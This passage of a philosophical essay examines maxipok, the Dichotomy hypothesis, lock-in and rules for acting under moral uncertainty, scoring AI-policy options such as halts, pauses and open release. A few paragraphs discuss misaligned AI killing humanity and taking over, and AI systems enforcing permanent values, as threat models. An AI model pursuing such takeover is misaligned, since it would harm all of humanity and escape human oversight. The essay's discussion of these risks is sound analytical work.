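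Getting from Dichotomy to maxipok requires two further assumptions. People must be able to change the chance of ending up in the bad group by a meaningful amount, and the differences within each group must be tiny compared with the gap between them. MacAskill and Assadi grant both. The best actions would then get nearly all their value from existential impact. Under their precise version of maxipok, in the decisions with the highest stakes, any action that is close to the best overall must also be close to the best in existential impact. Open release does not meet this condition when the line is at 90%, because it is the best option overall but has only half the existential impact of the long halt.

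Dichotomy looks doubtful at first. A dictator who ruled the world forever could make it anything from dreadful to wonderful, and most outcomes in between seem possible too. Three arguments might still support it.

Bostrom mentioned the idea that many civilisations, once good enough, would converge towards the best possible course over time. MacAskill and Assadi compare this to a planet's gravity, which captures any object that comes close enough. On this view, a civilisation good enough to reach 1% of the possible value would go on to reach 90%.

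Their answer starts with the immortal dictator, who might learn what is morally right and not care. He might also make sure he never learned it, if he thought it would change his goals. A more ordinary society could also make moral mistakes, put its own interests first, or be constrained by earlier decisions. Pressure from cultural evolution might push every society towards one form, but people who understood that pressure could probably work together to resist it.

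An economic argument makes convergence look more likely. Suppose a person's satisfaction is $U=f(x)+g(y)$, where $x$ is what they spend on themselves and $y$ is what they spend on moral aims. Extra spending on themselves soon adds little satisfaction, because there is only so much that anyone can enjoy, while extra spending on moral aims keeps adding about the same amount. People who became enormously rich would therefore spend nearly all their extra wealth on moral aims, even if they cared about them only weakly.

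MacAskill and Assadi reply that selfish wants can also keep growing. Someone might want to live as long as possible or collect star systems as a hobby. A person who wants to be the richest alive would stop wanting more wealth after succeeding, but many people competing for the title would always want more. Moral spending may go wrong too, for instance if people use their fortunes to build endless temples to their god. It is plausible that people who sincerely want to do whatever is right would share their evidence and come to hold similar moral beliefs, as a defender of convergence could argue, but nobody knows whether such people will be in charge.

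**Bounded value.** Perhaps there is a limit to how good the world can be, and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. One version adds up everyone's well-being and passes the total through a function with a ceiling:

$$V(o)=f\left(\sum_i v_i(o)\right)$$

Here $v_i(o)$ is person $i$'s well-being in outcome $o$, and $f$ is strictly increasing but bounded above. The view has some intuitive appeal. If we were guaranteed a peaceful world of a hundred billion very happy people, with little suffering and a restored natural environment, hardly anyone would trade it for a 99.9% chance of extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better.

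This argument works only if the limit falls within a narrow range. It must be low enough for most surviving civilisations to approach it, but high enough that today's world is still far below it, or there would be little to gain from protecting the future. Oddly, a limit would also make the good an action does depend on how well ancient societies lived or whether happy aliens exist, because their wellbeing would count towards the limit. And if the universe already contains a great deal of value, anything humans do changes the total only slightly. Over such a small range a curve is almost a straight line, so the view would give much the same advice as one without a limit.

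The most serious problem is that badness doesn't seem to have a limit. MacAskill and Assadi imagine a future solar system full of beings in extreme pain, and a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly before this began or create ten times as many victims. They find it plausible that ten times as many victims would be ten times as bad, in which case using the technology makes sense only if the chance of that outcome is below 10%. If goodness has a limit but badness doesn't, bad futures can differ enormously in value, and Dichotomy fails.

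It could even follow that humanity's survival is bad in expectation. There are roughly $10^{22}$ star systems within reach. If one happy solar system is close to the best possible outcome, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than $10^{22}$ times as bad as the best outcome is good. Even a tiny chance of such a universe would then outweigh everything good that might happen, and people with this view might want to hasten extinction, which is the opposite of maxipok. Such a universe may seem unlikely if beings could end lives that were worse than nothing, but captive animals or digital minds might have no such choice.

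**Extremity of the best.** Perhaps the best use of resources is so much better than the others that anything else is close to worthless by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi call whatever creates the most value from a given amount of resources "valorium". If pleasure were the only good, valorium might be a computer program that produced as much pleasure as possible per joule of energy. If the hypothesis is right, a civilisation will either make valorium and have an immensely valuable future, or make something else and have a future worth almost nothing.

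More precisely, the claim is that likely uses of resources that do some good but fall short of the best are worth, on average, less than a thousandth as much as the best ones. This depends on how future people are likely to use their resources, so it isn't enough to point out that almost all possible uses are worthless. Almost all ways of arranging matter fail to produce a working car, yet General Motors makes cars because it is trying to.

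The evidence about human experience is mixed. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the joy of love. In one survey, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people's sense of brightness, loudness and weight grows only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasant feelings behave the same way. Both could be true if pleasure grows slowly within one kind of experience but differs hugely between kinds. Holding a newborn child might be vastly better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

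We can also test the claim by asking people to choose between ten years that were all as good as the best moments of their lives and three days of the best experience any being could have, followed by years that felt neither good nor bad. Three days is about a 1,200th of ten years, so someone who chooses the ten years doesn't believe that the best possible experience is thousands of times better than the best they have known. But people may not be able to imagine the best possible experience. There is an evolutionary reason for pain to be stronger than joy, because an animal can die within minutes but can gain nothing as important in the same time. Beings with a different history might be capable of far more happiness. MacAskill and Assadi remain agnostic about whether the best possible experience is that much better.

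### Divided resources and doubt about Dichotomy

MacAskill and Assadi give two further arguments that they think count against Dichotomy even if valorium exists. One is that different groups may divide the universe's resources between them. If those who make valorium control 30% of the star systems, the future has about 30% of its possible value, and any other share is possible. The other is that individuals could split their wealth between good causes and selfish ones. Giving people with better values a slightly larger share when space settlement begins would therefore improve the future slightly, without preventing any catastrophe.

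This argument is strongest if there are few groups. If thousands of societies with independent values each took a small part of space, good and bad choices would largely average out, and most futures in which humanity survived would be worth about the same. Preventing extinction before space was divided could then matter more than trying to influence the average. But if a few powerful states or companies divided space, which seems quite possible, the outcome would depend heavily on who they were.

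They also argue that people should be uncertain whether civilisations converge, whether value has a limit and how extreme the best outcomes are. Someone who gives a 50% chance to a view on which every future is either good or worthless, and 50% to a view on which many fall in between, must expect a fair chance of an intermediate future.

A supporter of Dichotomy might answer that it should dominate the decision because far more is at stake if it is true. This depends on how to compare amounts of value between rival moral theories, which is itself in dispute. MacAskill and Assadi add that the same reasoning would favour still more extreme theories. If a theory on which the best uses of resources are a thousand times better than the rest deserves extra influence for that reason, a theory on which they are a hundred thousand times better deserves more, and one on which they are ten billion times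 better deserves more still. Nobody has good grounds for making each theory less likely in proportion to the increase in stakes, so the most extreme theory ends up determining the decision.

If Dichotomy is false, the possible gains from improving futures without catastrophe may be very large. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, gives an example close to his own views. In it, humanity has an 80% chance of getting through this century without an existential catastrophe, and the future would then be worth 10% of the best feasible one. Removing all the risk would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible value. Raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 100% without reducing the risk would gain 80% × 90%, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. Raising that value from 10% to just 12.5% would match the gain from removing all the risk.

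These figures compare two complete solutions, and nobody can achieve either. MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view is that the quality of the future is hard to improve, so he claims only that work on it is in the same range of priority as preventing catastrophe.

### Lock-in and the survival-only rule

Someone who rejects Dichotomy could still defend maxipok by claiming that only existential catastrophes have lasting effects. On this view, the effects of wars, dictatorships and changes in moral attitudes would eventually fade, so improving institutions today would make no difference a million years from now.

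MacAskill and Assadi point out that this argument supports a narrower rule than maxipok. If the effects of everything short of extinction eventually fade, then so will those of a tyranny or a period of stagnation, and altruists should maximise only the probability that human-originating civilisation survives. This survival-only rule would also remove AI alignment from the list of priorities, although misaligned AI ranks first among the risks in Toby Ord's *The Precipice*. A misaligned AI system that killed every human would itself be a product of humanity, so the civilisation it built would count as human-originating, and the takeover would be an acceptable outcome under the rule.

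The rule therefore differs even from the extinction definition, which counts AI systems killing everyone as a catastrophe. Suppose that every extinction in the worked example comes from an AI takeover that leaves a machine civilisation behind, except for the 4 points that open release adds through misuse, which would leave no civilisation. The long halt, the pause and interpretability research would then be no better than doing nothing, and open release would come last. People who want to prevent an AI takeover need to believe that the kind of civilisation that survives has lasting importance, but that belief also gives them a reason to care about changes smaller than a takeover.

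*Lock-in* would have lasting effects. MacAskill and Assadi use the term for civilisation entering, or starting to drift towards, a state that it is extremely unlikely ever to leave. They think a lock-in this century is reasonably likely, and at least as likely as extinction.

Values could become locked in through AGI. A government or company might have AI systems enforce a constitution. Unlike human officials, these systems could copy themselves exactly, keep backups in many places and compare themselves with their original versions to check that their goals had not changed. Values could also become locked in through the division of space. Attackers would have to cross enormous distances and find their targets from light years away, and defenders could put clouds of dust in their path or threaten to destroy whatever the attackers wanted. If a small force could hold a star system against a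 much larger one, the first settlers might keep their territory forever and govern it by their own values.

Events before either of these could have permanent effects too. A dictator might at first be able to hold power for only ten years, but in that time he could develop the means to stay for another twenty. If AGI arrived during those twenty years, he might use it to make his rule permanent.

It is less clear that a lock-in would last for millions of years. AI systems that kept learning about the world might come to interpret their original goals differently, and rare accidents add up over long periods. Bostrom similarly argues that the longer the period considered, the more likely a stagnant civilisation is to either advance or collapse. This also weakens the case against the long halt, since a halt of a few thousand years would be a delay rather than a catastrophe. But even a temporary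 state of affairs can affect most of the future's value. If rival settlers divided up the nearby galaxies during a dictator's reign, his successors might never get them back.

MacAskill and Assadi want altruists to widen their aims from existential risk to what they call *grand challenges*, events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. Their examples include the legal rights of digital minds, the rules for dividing up outer space and the design of the first global institutions. They also suggest postponing irreversible decisions.

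### Maxipok as a rule of thumb

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who has also written against strong versions of maxipok, objects to how MacAskill and Assadi frame the question. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, he argues that maxipok is a heuristic, so it can't be true or false, and that we should judge it by how often it gives good answers compared with other simple rules. The precise version they attack seems to him much stronger than the original rule, and he isn't sure he would have accepted it even when he broadly believed in maxipok. He thinks refuting that version shows only that some excellent actions do little to prevent catastrophe. Before giving up the rule, he would want practical guidance for finding those actions, and an argument that people who looked for them would do better than people who followed maxipok. He thinks MacAskill and Assadi's paper offers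 some suggestions but no such argument.

This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks a single counterexample refutes a rule of thumb. But a rule of thumb can also be unreliable in an identifiable kind of case, and Maxipok is. It works well when an intervention lowers the risk of catastrophe and leaves everything else alone, as interpretability research roughly does in the worked table. It works badly when an intervention lowers that risk in exchange for worse institutions or lost progress. World governments and long halts do this, and they are the interventions people most need help judging.

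Cotton-Barratt also proposes a weaker form of Dichotomy that he finds more plausible. It concerns only lock-ins that have predictable long-term effects and lead away from the best outcomes. He suggests that most of these would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. They would then be existential catastrophes, so a follower of maxipok would already be trying to prevent them. He admits there are exceptions, such as a universe divided equally between good and useless civilisations.

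If he is right, the choice of threshold matters much less. The stagnant and tyrannical futures in the worked example would be worth less than 10 points instead of 40, so they would be catastrophes whether the threshold was 50% or 90%. Someone following maxipok would choose open release at either threshold, and so would someone maximising expected value. Strong World Government would also become an unlikely case, because a permanent authoritarian regime would usually destroy far more than 5% of the future's value. The disagreement would then be about whether moderate permanent losses are common. There is little evidence either way, since no human institution has lasted long enough to provide it.

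A reader commenting on Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a short version of the paper, thinks maxipok's main problem is the more practical one that nobody knows how to reduce existential risk. Slowing AI development might reduce it, but so might pressing on in the hope of solving alignment before someone careless builds a dangerous system. The objection is serious, but it applies to every rule that depends on the consequences of actions. It applies even more to MacAskill and Assadi's alternative, because its followers must also estimate how today's institutions will affect the value of the distant future.

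Maxipok may also be easier to coordinate on. The governments of the United States, China and Russia could plausibly agree not to do anything that might end the world. They would find it much harder to agree on which values or institutions should last forever, or even on a procedure for deciding. Rivals who thought a permanent settlement was near might also take drastic steps to make sure it suited them.

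But an agreement of this kind would most naturally rest on the extinction definition, because rivals can all recognise extinction without agreeing on what makes the future valuable. Bostrom's maxipok also covers futures that are flawed beyond repair, and rival governments may well see each other's victory as one of them. In the worked example, a coalition that agreed only on preventing extinction would choose the long halt, and people who count permanent stagnation or tyranny as catastrophes would have good reason not to join.

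## Expected value across weighted definitions

To apply maxipok, people must settle on one definition of catastrophe. Someone who gives all three definitions some credence could instead score every intervention under each definition and average the scores, giving more weight to the definitions they find more credible. Philosophers have developed this approach for the broader problem of how to act when unsure which moral theory is true.

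### Averaging over moral theories

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, call their rule *maximising expected choiceworthiness*. An option's choiceworthiness under a theory is the strength of the reasons for choosing it if that theory is true. If $P(T_j)$ is a person's credence in theory $T_j$, and $c_j(A)$ is the choiceworthiness of option $A$ under that theory, the option's expected choiceworthiness is

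$$EC(A)=\sum_{j} P(T_j)\,c_j(A)$$

The person should choose the option with the highest total.

In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) give the example of Susan, a doctor with one vial of a drug and two dying patients, a woman and a chimpanzee. The whole vial would bring the woman to a welfare level of 50, or the chimpanzee to 100. Giving each half would bring both to 49. Susan thinks it equally likely that a chimpanzee's welfare counts as much as a human's and that it counts for nothing.

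Giving everything to the woman is worth 50 on either view. Giving everything to the chimpanzee is worth 100 on one view and 0 on the other, and splitting the vial is worth 98 and 49 respectively. The averages are 50, 50 and 73.5, so Susan should split the vial. She knows that this is slightly wrong whichever view is true, but either of the other choices has an even chance of being very wrong.

### Why treat moral doubt like doubt about facts

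The formula is the standard one for decisions under uncertainty about facts, with moral theories in place of possible states of the world. Makins (2025) restates the main argument for using it in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*. We don't use different decision theories for the weather, elections and financial markets, so we would need a special reason to use a different one for morality.

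One possible reason is that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise, so it makes little sense to speak of their chances. But mathematical truths could not have been otherwise either. Suppose a bet pays $1 if the 1,000th decimal digit of π is a 7. A person who hasn't worked out the digit should pay up to 10 cents for the bet, even though the answer is already fixed.

*Moral Uncertainty* also describes a woman deciding whether to eat chicken. She is sure that she shouldn't eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons, and she can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. If the two doubts called for different decision rules, it could be very important for her to find out before dinner which one she had, and that seems absurd.

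Doubts about catastrophe are often mixed in this way, as Carlsmith's doubt about disempowerment was. A foundation that applies a single rule to both kinds of doubt can act without separating them.

The formula needs numbers, which many moral views don't provide. Makins's example is the Ten Commandments, which forbid certain acts without ranking them or scoring how bad they are. Definitions of catastrophe mostly avoid this problem, because under each one an intervention changes the probability of catastrophe. The problem remains for anyone who thinks gambling with everyone's lives is simply forbidden, because they have no number to enter.

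Côté (2023), in *There Is No Such Thing as Expected Moral Choice-Worthiness*, makes the stronger claim that expected choiceworthiness is undefined under very minimal assumptions about what a moral theory is. This is a problem for the rule as a general account of moral uncertainty, but it matters less for a choice with three definitions and a number in every cell, because the average can be calculated.

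### Running the rule on the worked table

MacAskill and Ord allow the "theories" in the formula to be partial theories or single moral considerations, so a definition of catastrophe can take the place of a theory. The calculation starts with a list of options that exclude one another, including doing nothing. Each option's value under a definition is the reduction in risk from the worked table. Multiplying each value by the definition's weight and adding the results gives the option's score. With equal weights, the long halt scores

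$$\tfrac13(8)+\tfrac13(4)+\tfrac13(-6)=2.00$$

The pause scores 1.67, open release and interpretability research score 1.00 each, and doing nothing scores 0.

The baseline risks are 12%, 20% and 30%, so someone who gives the three definitions equal weight thinks there is a 20.67% chance of a catastrophe in the correct sense, whichever sense that is. The long halt lowers that chance to 18.67%. Someone who maximises expected choiceworthiness here is following maxipok without knowing which outcomes are acceptable. This assumes that a percentage point of risk matters equally under every definition, which people will reject if they think more is at stake under one of them.

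The long halt's lead depends on the weights. Let $p$ be the weight on the curtailed-potential definition, with the rest split equally between the other two.

| Intervention | Score | $p=1/3$ | $p=0.375$ | $p=0.40$ | $p=0.50$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | 6 − 12p | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Pause with an end date | 3 − 4p | 1.67 | 1.50 | 1.40 | 1.00 |
| Open release | −1 + 6p | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.40 | 2.00 |
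| Interpretability research | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The long halt leads if $p$ is below 0.375, the pause leads from there to 0.40, and open release leads above 0.40. At 0.50 the long halt is no better than doing nothing, and above that it is harmful. A person who can say only that $p$ lies between 0.3 and 0.5 therefore cannot tell which option is best.

The thresholds also depend on how the remaining weight is split. If it all goes to the extinction definition, the long halt leads until $p$ reaches 0.44, and open release leads once $p$ passes 0.57. If it all goes to the disempowerment definition, open release leads once $p$ passes 0.15, and the pause never leads.

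Interpretability research is the only option with a positive value under every definition, but no weighting gives it the highest expected value. It lowers risk by 1 point under each definition. A lottery with a 9/14 chance of choosing the pause and a 5/14 chance of choosing open release lowers risk by an average of 1.14 points under the extinction and curtailed-potential definitions and 2 points under the disempowerment definition. The lottery therefore scores above 1 under any weighting, so at least one of the pause and open release must too.

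A cautious person might want to reward interpretability research for being safe under every definition. *Moral Uncertainty* allows a risk-averse version of its rule if risk aversion is right for uncertainty about facts. One such version, based on the philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk, starts from an option's worst score and adds each possible improvement multiplied by the square of its probability. With equal weights, interpretability research still scores 1, but the pause drops to 0.56, open release to −1.00 and the long halt to −1.11.

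However, this calculation applies caution only to doubt about definitions. The entries in the worked table already average over factual doubts, such as whether an AI system will try to take control. If both kinds of doubt deserve the same treatment, the person should be cautious about them together. The only possible results are then a catastrophe in the correct sense or no catastrophe. If all catastrophes are equally bad, even a very cautious person will prefer the option that makes a catastrophe least likely, which restores the original ranking.

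Interpretability research does better if governments can combine it with another intervention. A government that halts AI development can still pay researchers to study existing systems, so the list should include a halt with research as a separate option. If the effects are additive, this option scores 3.00 with equal weights, and adding the research to any other intervention also raises that intervention's score by 1.

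### Where the weights come from

A weight is a person's credence, which could mean either the credence they have or the one their evidence supports. Baker (2024) points out in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord don't commit to either reading. The difference could matter a great deal to a foundation whose staff have spent their careers on pandemics. They may give the extinction definition a high weight out of habit, and they should correct for this if weights are meant to reflect the evidence.

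People who act for others, or build machines that will, may need weights that aren't just their own. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2021) trained simple AI agents to act on several ethical theories at once. They suggest taking the credence in each theory from the designer's beliefs or from a survey of the people affected.

Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki (2023), in *Towards Theory-based Moral AI*, combined the judgements of three language models, each trained on examples meant to reflect a different ethical theory. They gave each theory the same weight because they considered its support in a survey of philosophers roughly equal to that of the others (32% for consequentialism, 31% for deontology and 37% for virtue ethics).

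Rounding like this can matter. Suppose a survey about catastrophe found the same shares for the extinction, disempowerment and curtailed-potential definitions, in that order. The long halt would still lead the pause, but by 0.05 instead of the 0.33 that equal weights give. If one respondent in a hundred switched to curtailed potential, the pause would lead.

A survey also measures how popular a definition is, which may differ from how likely it is to be right. People may favour the extinction definition because it is easy to apply. If respondents must pick one answer, someone who is 51% sure of it counts the same as someone who is certain. Asking each person for a full set of weights and averaging them would account for these differences in confidence, but the result would still measure popularity.

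A foundation bound by its charter can base its weights on its founders' letters and speeches. Each weight is then the estimated probability that the founders meant that definition, so the weights could be quite different from the staff's own views about what matters.

### Counting the same thing twice

Because the definitions are nested, rescaling a person's confidence levels to add up to 100% gives the wrong weights. Suppose someone is certain that extinction would be a catastrophe, 80% sure that permanent disempowerment would be, and 60% sure that other permanent losses of potential would be. These figures add up to 240%. Dividing each by 2.4 gives weights of about 0.42, 0.33 and 0.25, which put the long halt first with a score of 3.17.

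But the 60% is already included in the 80%, because anyone who counts other losses of potential as catastrophes also counts disempowerment. The chance that the extinction definition is the right one is the chance that extinction counts and disempowerment doesn't, which is 20%. The correct weights are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. Open release now leads with 2.6, and the long halt falls to −1.2, which is worse than doing nothing. (The subtraction works only when the definitions are strictly nested, as they are in the worked example.)

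A weighted sum over nested definitions gives each outcome a badness equal to the total weight of the definitions that include it. With equal weights, extinction counts for 1, disempowerment with survivors for 2/3, and other losses of potential, such as permanent stagnation, for 1/3. That is reasonable for someone who is unsure whether the last two are catastrophes at all. Someone who is convinced that all three are equally bad should give the curtailed-potential definition, which includes all of them, a weight of 1. If they chose equal weights just to show that all three matter, they would unintentionally treat extinction as three times as bad as permanent stagnation.

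People can also double-count probabilities by giving the curtailed-potential definition less weight because permanent stagnation seems unlikely. The risks in the table already account for that low probability.

*Moral Uncertainty* warns against a similar mistake in answering the objection that its rule asks too much of people. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries must give away a large part of their income. Everyone agrees that giving is permitted, so even a small credence in Singer's view seems to make giving the better choice. The book replies that the size of the sacrifice is a reason to give his view less credence, and that using it again as an objection to the rule gives it too much influence. In the same way, people who distrust the value judgements behind the curtailed-potential definition can lower its weight, but they shouldn't then demand a bigger margin before acting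 on it.

### Following the most credible view

*My favourite theory* is a simpler rule that needs no averaging: people do whatever is right according to the view they find most credible. Suppose the weights are 0.35 for the extinction definition, 0.25 for disempowerment and 0.40 for curtailed potential. Curtailed potential has the most weight, so someone following this rule chooses open release. Someone maximising expected choiceworthiness chooses the pause, which scores 1.5, compared with 1.4 for the long halt and 1.1 for open release.

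Suppose this person notices that the curtailed-potential definition comes in two versions. The versions differ on some unusual futures that none of the four interventions affects, and each seems equally likely to be right. Each version gets a weight of 0.20, so the extinction definition now has the highest weight, at 0.35. The follower of "my favourite theory" therefore switches to the long halt, even though nothing about AI or the interventions has changed. The expected scores stay the same, because the two weights add up to the old weight of 0.40 and multiply the same numbers as before.

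Averaging avoids this problem only if people who split a definition also split its weight. If a committee instead gave every definition on the list equal weight, the combined weight of the two curtailed-potential versions would rise from 1/3 to 1/2, and open release would overtake the long halt.

My favourite theory therefore needs a principle for deciding when two views count as one. Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, discusses a principle he proposed earlier with Olle Torpman, which treats two views as the same only if a person is certain they will never require different choices. This makes the count less arbitrary but divides views very finely. MacAskill and Ord imagine someone who is 98% sure that helping the worst off deserves extra priority but unsure how much. She has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of this view and 2% in utilitarianism, so utilitarianism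 is her favourite theory, even when its answer is wrong according to all 98 versions.

The curtailed-potential definition has the same problem. The share of value that must be lost to count as a catastrophe could be 50%, 60% or 90%, and each threshold could lead to a different choice in some cases. A person could therefore be nearly sure that the extinction definition is too narrow and still end up following it.

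Gustafsson rejects this objection. He argues that if the versions belong together, there must be a principled way to group views, and supporters of My Favourite Theory can use it. If the objection is instead that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, it relies on a different rule, which can lead them through a series of choices that leaves them worse off than when they started. In the catastrophe example, following that rule would also mean choosing the long halt, because it has a 60% chance of being the best option, however much harm it does in the other 40% of cases.

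But Gustafsson has since given up my favourite theory for another reason. Suppose a foundation gives two definitions of catastrophe 50% each. It knows that a new argument will soon raise one of them to 60%, but not which. It will then choose between a bold project, worth 5 under the newly favoured definition and 1 under the other, and a compromise worth 4 under both. If it follows its favourite, it will always choose the bold project. Whichever definition is correct, the argument has a 60% chance of favouring it, so this plan has an expected value of

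$$0.6\times5+0.4\times1=3.4$$

Always choosing the compromise is worth 4, so the foundation can know in advance that following its favourite is the worse plan under both definitions.

This comparison doesn't require weighing a gain under one definition against a gain under the other, so it works even for people who think such comparisons are meaningless. Gustafsson shows that other rules designed to avoid such comparisons have the same fault. A foundation that maximised expected choiceworthiness would choose the compromise both times, but to calculate it, the foundation would need a common scale for the two definitions, which Gustafsson considers the rule's main drawback.

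## Comparing the stakes of rival definitions

Expected choiceworthiness adds scores from different definitions, so the scores must be on the same scale. The calculations so far have assumed that a percentage point of risk matters equally under every definition, which isn't necessarily true.

Suppose one person adopts the extinction definition because extinction would kill the roughly 8 billion people now alive, and another adopts the curtailed-potential definition because of the $10^{16}$ future lives that Bostrom thinks Earth could support. Counted in lives, a percentage point of risk on the second view is worth about 1.25 million times as much as one on the first. But if extinction would destroy all value and permanent stagnation would leave 40% of it, a percentage point of stagnation risk matters 60% as much as a percentage point of extinction risk.

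Let $k$ be the value of one point of curtailed-potential risk, measured in points of extinction risk, and keep the value of one point of disempowerment risk at 1. Multiplying the last column of the worked table by $k$ and weighting the three definitions equally gives these scores.

| Intervention | Score | $k=1$ | $k=1.25$ | $k=1.5$ | $k=2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long halt | (12 − 6k)/3 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
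| Pause with an end date | (6 − k)/3 | 1.67 | 1.58 | 1.50 | 1.33 |
| Open release | (−2 + 5k)/3 | 1.00 | 1.42 | 1.83 | 2.67 |
| Interpretability research | (2 + k)/3 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 1.33 |

The long halt ranks first if $k$ is below 1.2, the pause if $k$ is between 1.2 and 1.33, and open release if $k$ is higher, so a small disagreement about stakes can change the choice. Raising $k$ from 1 to 1.2 has the same effect on the ranking as raising the weight of the curtailed-potential definition from 0.33 to 0.375. One person may therefore favour open release because they think that definition is probably right, and another because they think it is less likely to be right but that more is at stake if it is.

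### Why no fact fixes the rate

Someone with a single theory of value can compare the stakes of two definitions by asking how much value each outcome would destroy. The comparison becomes difficult when the definitions represent rival views about what matters. A person who is certain of the extinction definition will choose whatever makes extinction least likely, whether she scores extinction as −1 or as −1,000. Her unit is arbitrary, so her choices cannot show how it compares with the unit of someone who is certain of the curtailed-potential definition.

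MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply in *Moral Uncertainty* that people compare stakes across moral views all the time. Most would agree, for example, that killing animals is a much worse wrong if animals have the same rights as humans than if they don't. They also think that two theories can rank every option identically and still assign different stakes. They imagine Ursula, who at first thinks that wrongful acts are ten times as bad as wrongful omissions and later decides that the two are equally bad. She may have concluded that letting people die is worse than she thought, and might look back in horror at the times she did so. Or she may have concluded that killing is less bad than she thought, and might blame killers less.

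A person who switches from the extinction definition to the curtailed-potential one may now think that stagnation is as bad as she used to think extinction was, which makes $k$ equal to 1. Or she may think that extinction is no worse than she used to think stagnation was, which makes $k$ less than 1.

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord conclude that many theories share an independent scale of choiceworthiness, and that people can spread their credence over where a theory might fall on it. The average then depends on which stakes are held fixed. Suppose $k$ is equally likely to be 0.5 or 2. If the stakes of extinction are fixed, $k$ averages 1.25, and the pause ranks first. If the stakes of curtailed potential are fixed, a point of extinction risk is worth either 2 or 0.5 points of curtailed-potential risk. That average is also 1.25, but it is equivalent to a $k$ of 0.8, so the long halt ranks first.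 An independent scale would settle which calculation is right. But as Baker points out, a theory and its higher-stakes version give the same verdicts for the same reasons, so people have little except intuition to choose between them.

### Putting the definitions on one scale

Another approach is to pick a feature that every view has and treat it as equally large across views. *Beyond Existential Risk* lists five of these normalisations and applies them to all physically possible outcomes. The next table applies them to the five options in the worked table, with no action set to zero. It shows how many points of extinction risk a point of each of the other risks is worth, and which option ranks first if the definitions have equal weight.

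| Normalisation | What is set equal across definitions | Disempowerment point | Curtailed-potential point | Leading option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Gap between the best and worst options | 3.00 | 1.09 | Long halt |
| Best to zero | Gap between the best option and no action | 2.00 | 1.60 | Open release |
| Worst to zero | Gap between the worst option and no action | Undefined | 0.67 | None |
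| Variance | Spread of the options around their average | 3.03 | 1.13 | Long halt |
| Shared standard | Gap between two chosen outcomes, here extinction and a future without catastrophe | 1.00 | 1.00 | Long halt |

Worst to zero fails because no option is worse than doing nothing under the disempowerment definition, so there is no gap to set equal. The shared standard gives a rate of 1 only because extinction is the standard. If everyone agreed instead on the value of saving one life today, the two people who counted lives would again get a rate of 1.25 million. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli suggested that a standard pair of acts could define the unit of choiceworthiness, much as a metal cylinder once defined the kilogram. *Moral Uncertainty* objects that moral theories disagree too much about any such pair. Extinction has the same problem as a standard, since some views in population ethics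 don't count the absence of future people as a loss.

### The case for variance

MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, defend the variance method as a way to give views "equal say", so that two views with the same credence have the same influence on decisions. They argue that range normalisation fails to do this. In their example, Sophie has 1% credence in an absolute ban on lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism whose values run from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy ones. Under range normalisation, telling a lie is as bad on the first view as condemning ten billion people to agony is on the second, so Sophie shouldn't lie even to save her family from a murderer at the door. The absolutist view has this much influence because it puts nearly every option at the top or the bottom of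 its scale.

Variance normalisation subtracts each view's average from its scores and divides by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. With $n$ options, each view can be plotted as a point in $n$-dimensional space, with its scores as coordinates. A view that is indifferent between all the options lies on the line where every coordinate is the same, and it has no influence on the decision. A view's influence can be measured by its distance from this line, which is proportional to the standard deviation of its scores. Giving every view equal influence on this measure therefore means giving their scores equal variance.

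The result depends on how distance is measured. Using only the largest difference on any one option gives range normalisation again, and adding up the absolute differences gives a third method, based on the average distance from the median. The authors prefer ordinary straight-line distance because it treats all directions alike, but they admit that this choice isn't obviously right.

They also argue from voting power. They measure a view's voting power by how much better, by that view's own standard, a person should expect her decision to be if she becomes very slightly more confident in the view. Under certain assumptions about her prior beliefs, only variance normalisation makes this gain equal for every view. If the measure counts only the chance that her decision changes, and not how much the change matters, a different method equalises voting power. Variance normalisation is the only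 method that both arguments support, so they tentatively prefer it.

In the worked table, the standard deviations are 4.02 for extinction, 1.33 for disempowerment and 3.54 for curtailed potential. Dividing each column by its standard deviation, and splitting the weight not given to curtailed potential equally between the other two definitions, puts the long halt first until curtailed potential has a weight of about 0.42, and open release first after that. The pause never leads, largely because it scores 2 on disempowerment while the halt scores 4, and variance normalisation makes a disempowerment point worth about three extinction points. That rate is high only because these interventions do little to the risk of disempowerment, not because anyone thinks losing control is three times as bad as extinction.

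### Which options are on the list

The variance also depends on how people list their options. Suppose a government lists open release twice, once for each of two software licences with the same effects. The weight on curtailed potential at which open release overtakes the long halt then rises from 0.420 to 0.434. A government that uses a weight of 0.43 would switch from open release to the halt because it had listed open release twice.

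*Moral Uncertainty* solves this problem by giving each option a size, so that splitting an option also splits its size. The two licences together would then count as much as open release did before it was split. But someone still has to decide how large each option is, which matters when an option is new.

For example, suppose someone adds the option of installing a permanent dictator, which raises the risk of curtailed potential by 40 points and leaves the other two risks unchanged. Nobody would choose it, but it makes the other differences in the curtailed-potential column look small. If every option has the same size, open release then overtakes the long halt only when curtailed potential has a weight of about 0.76.

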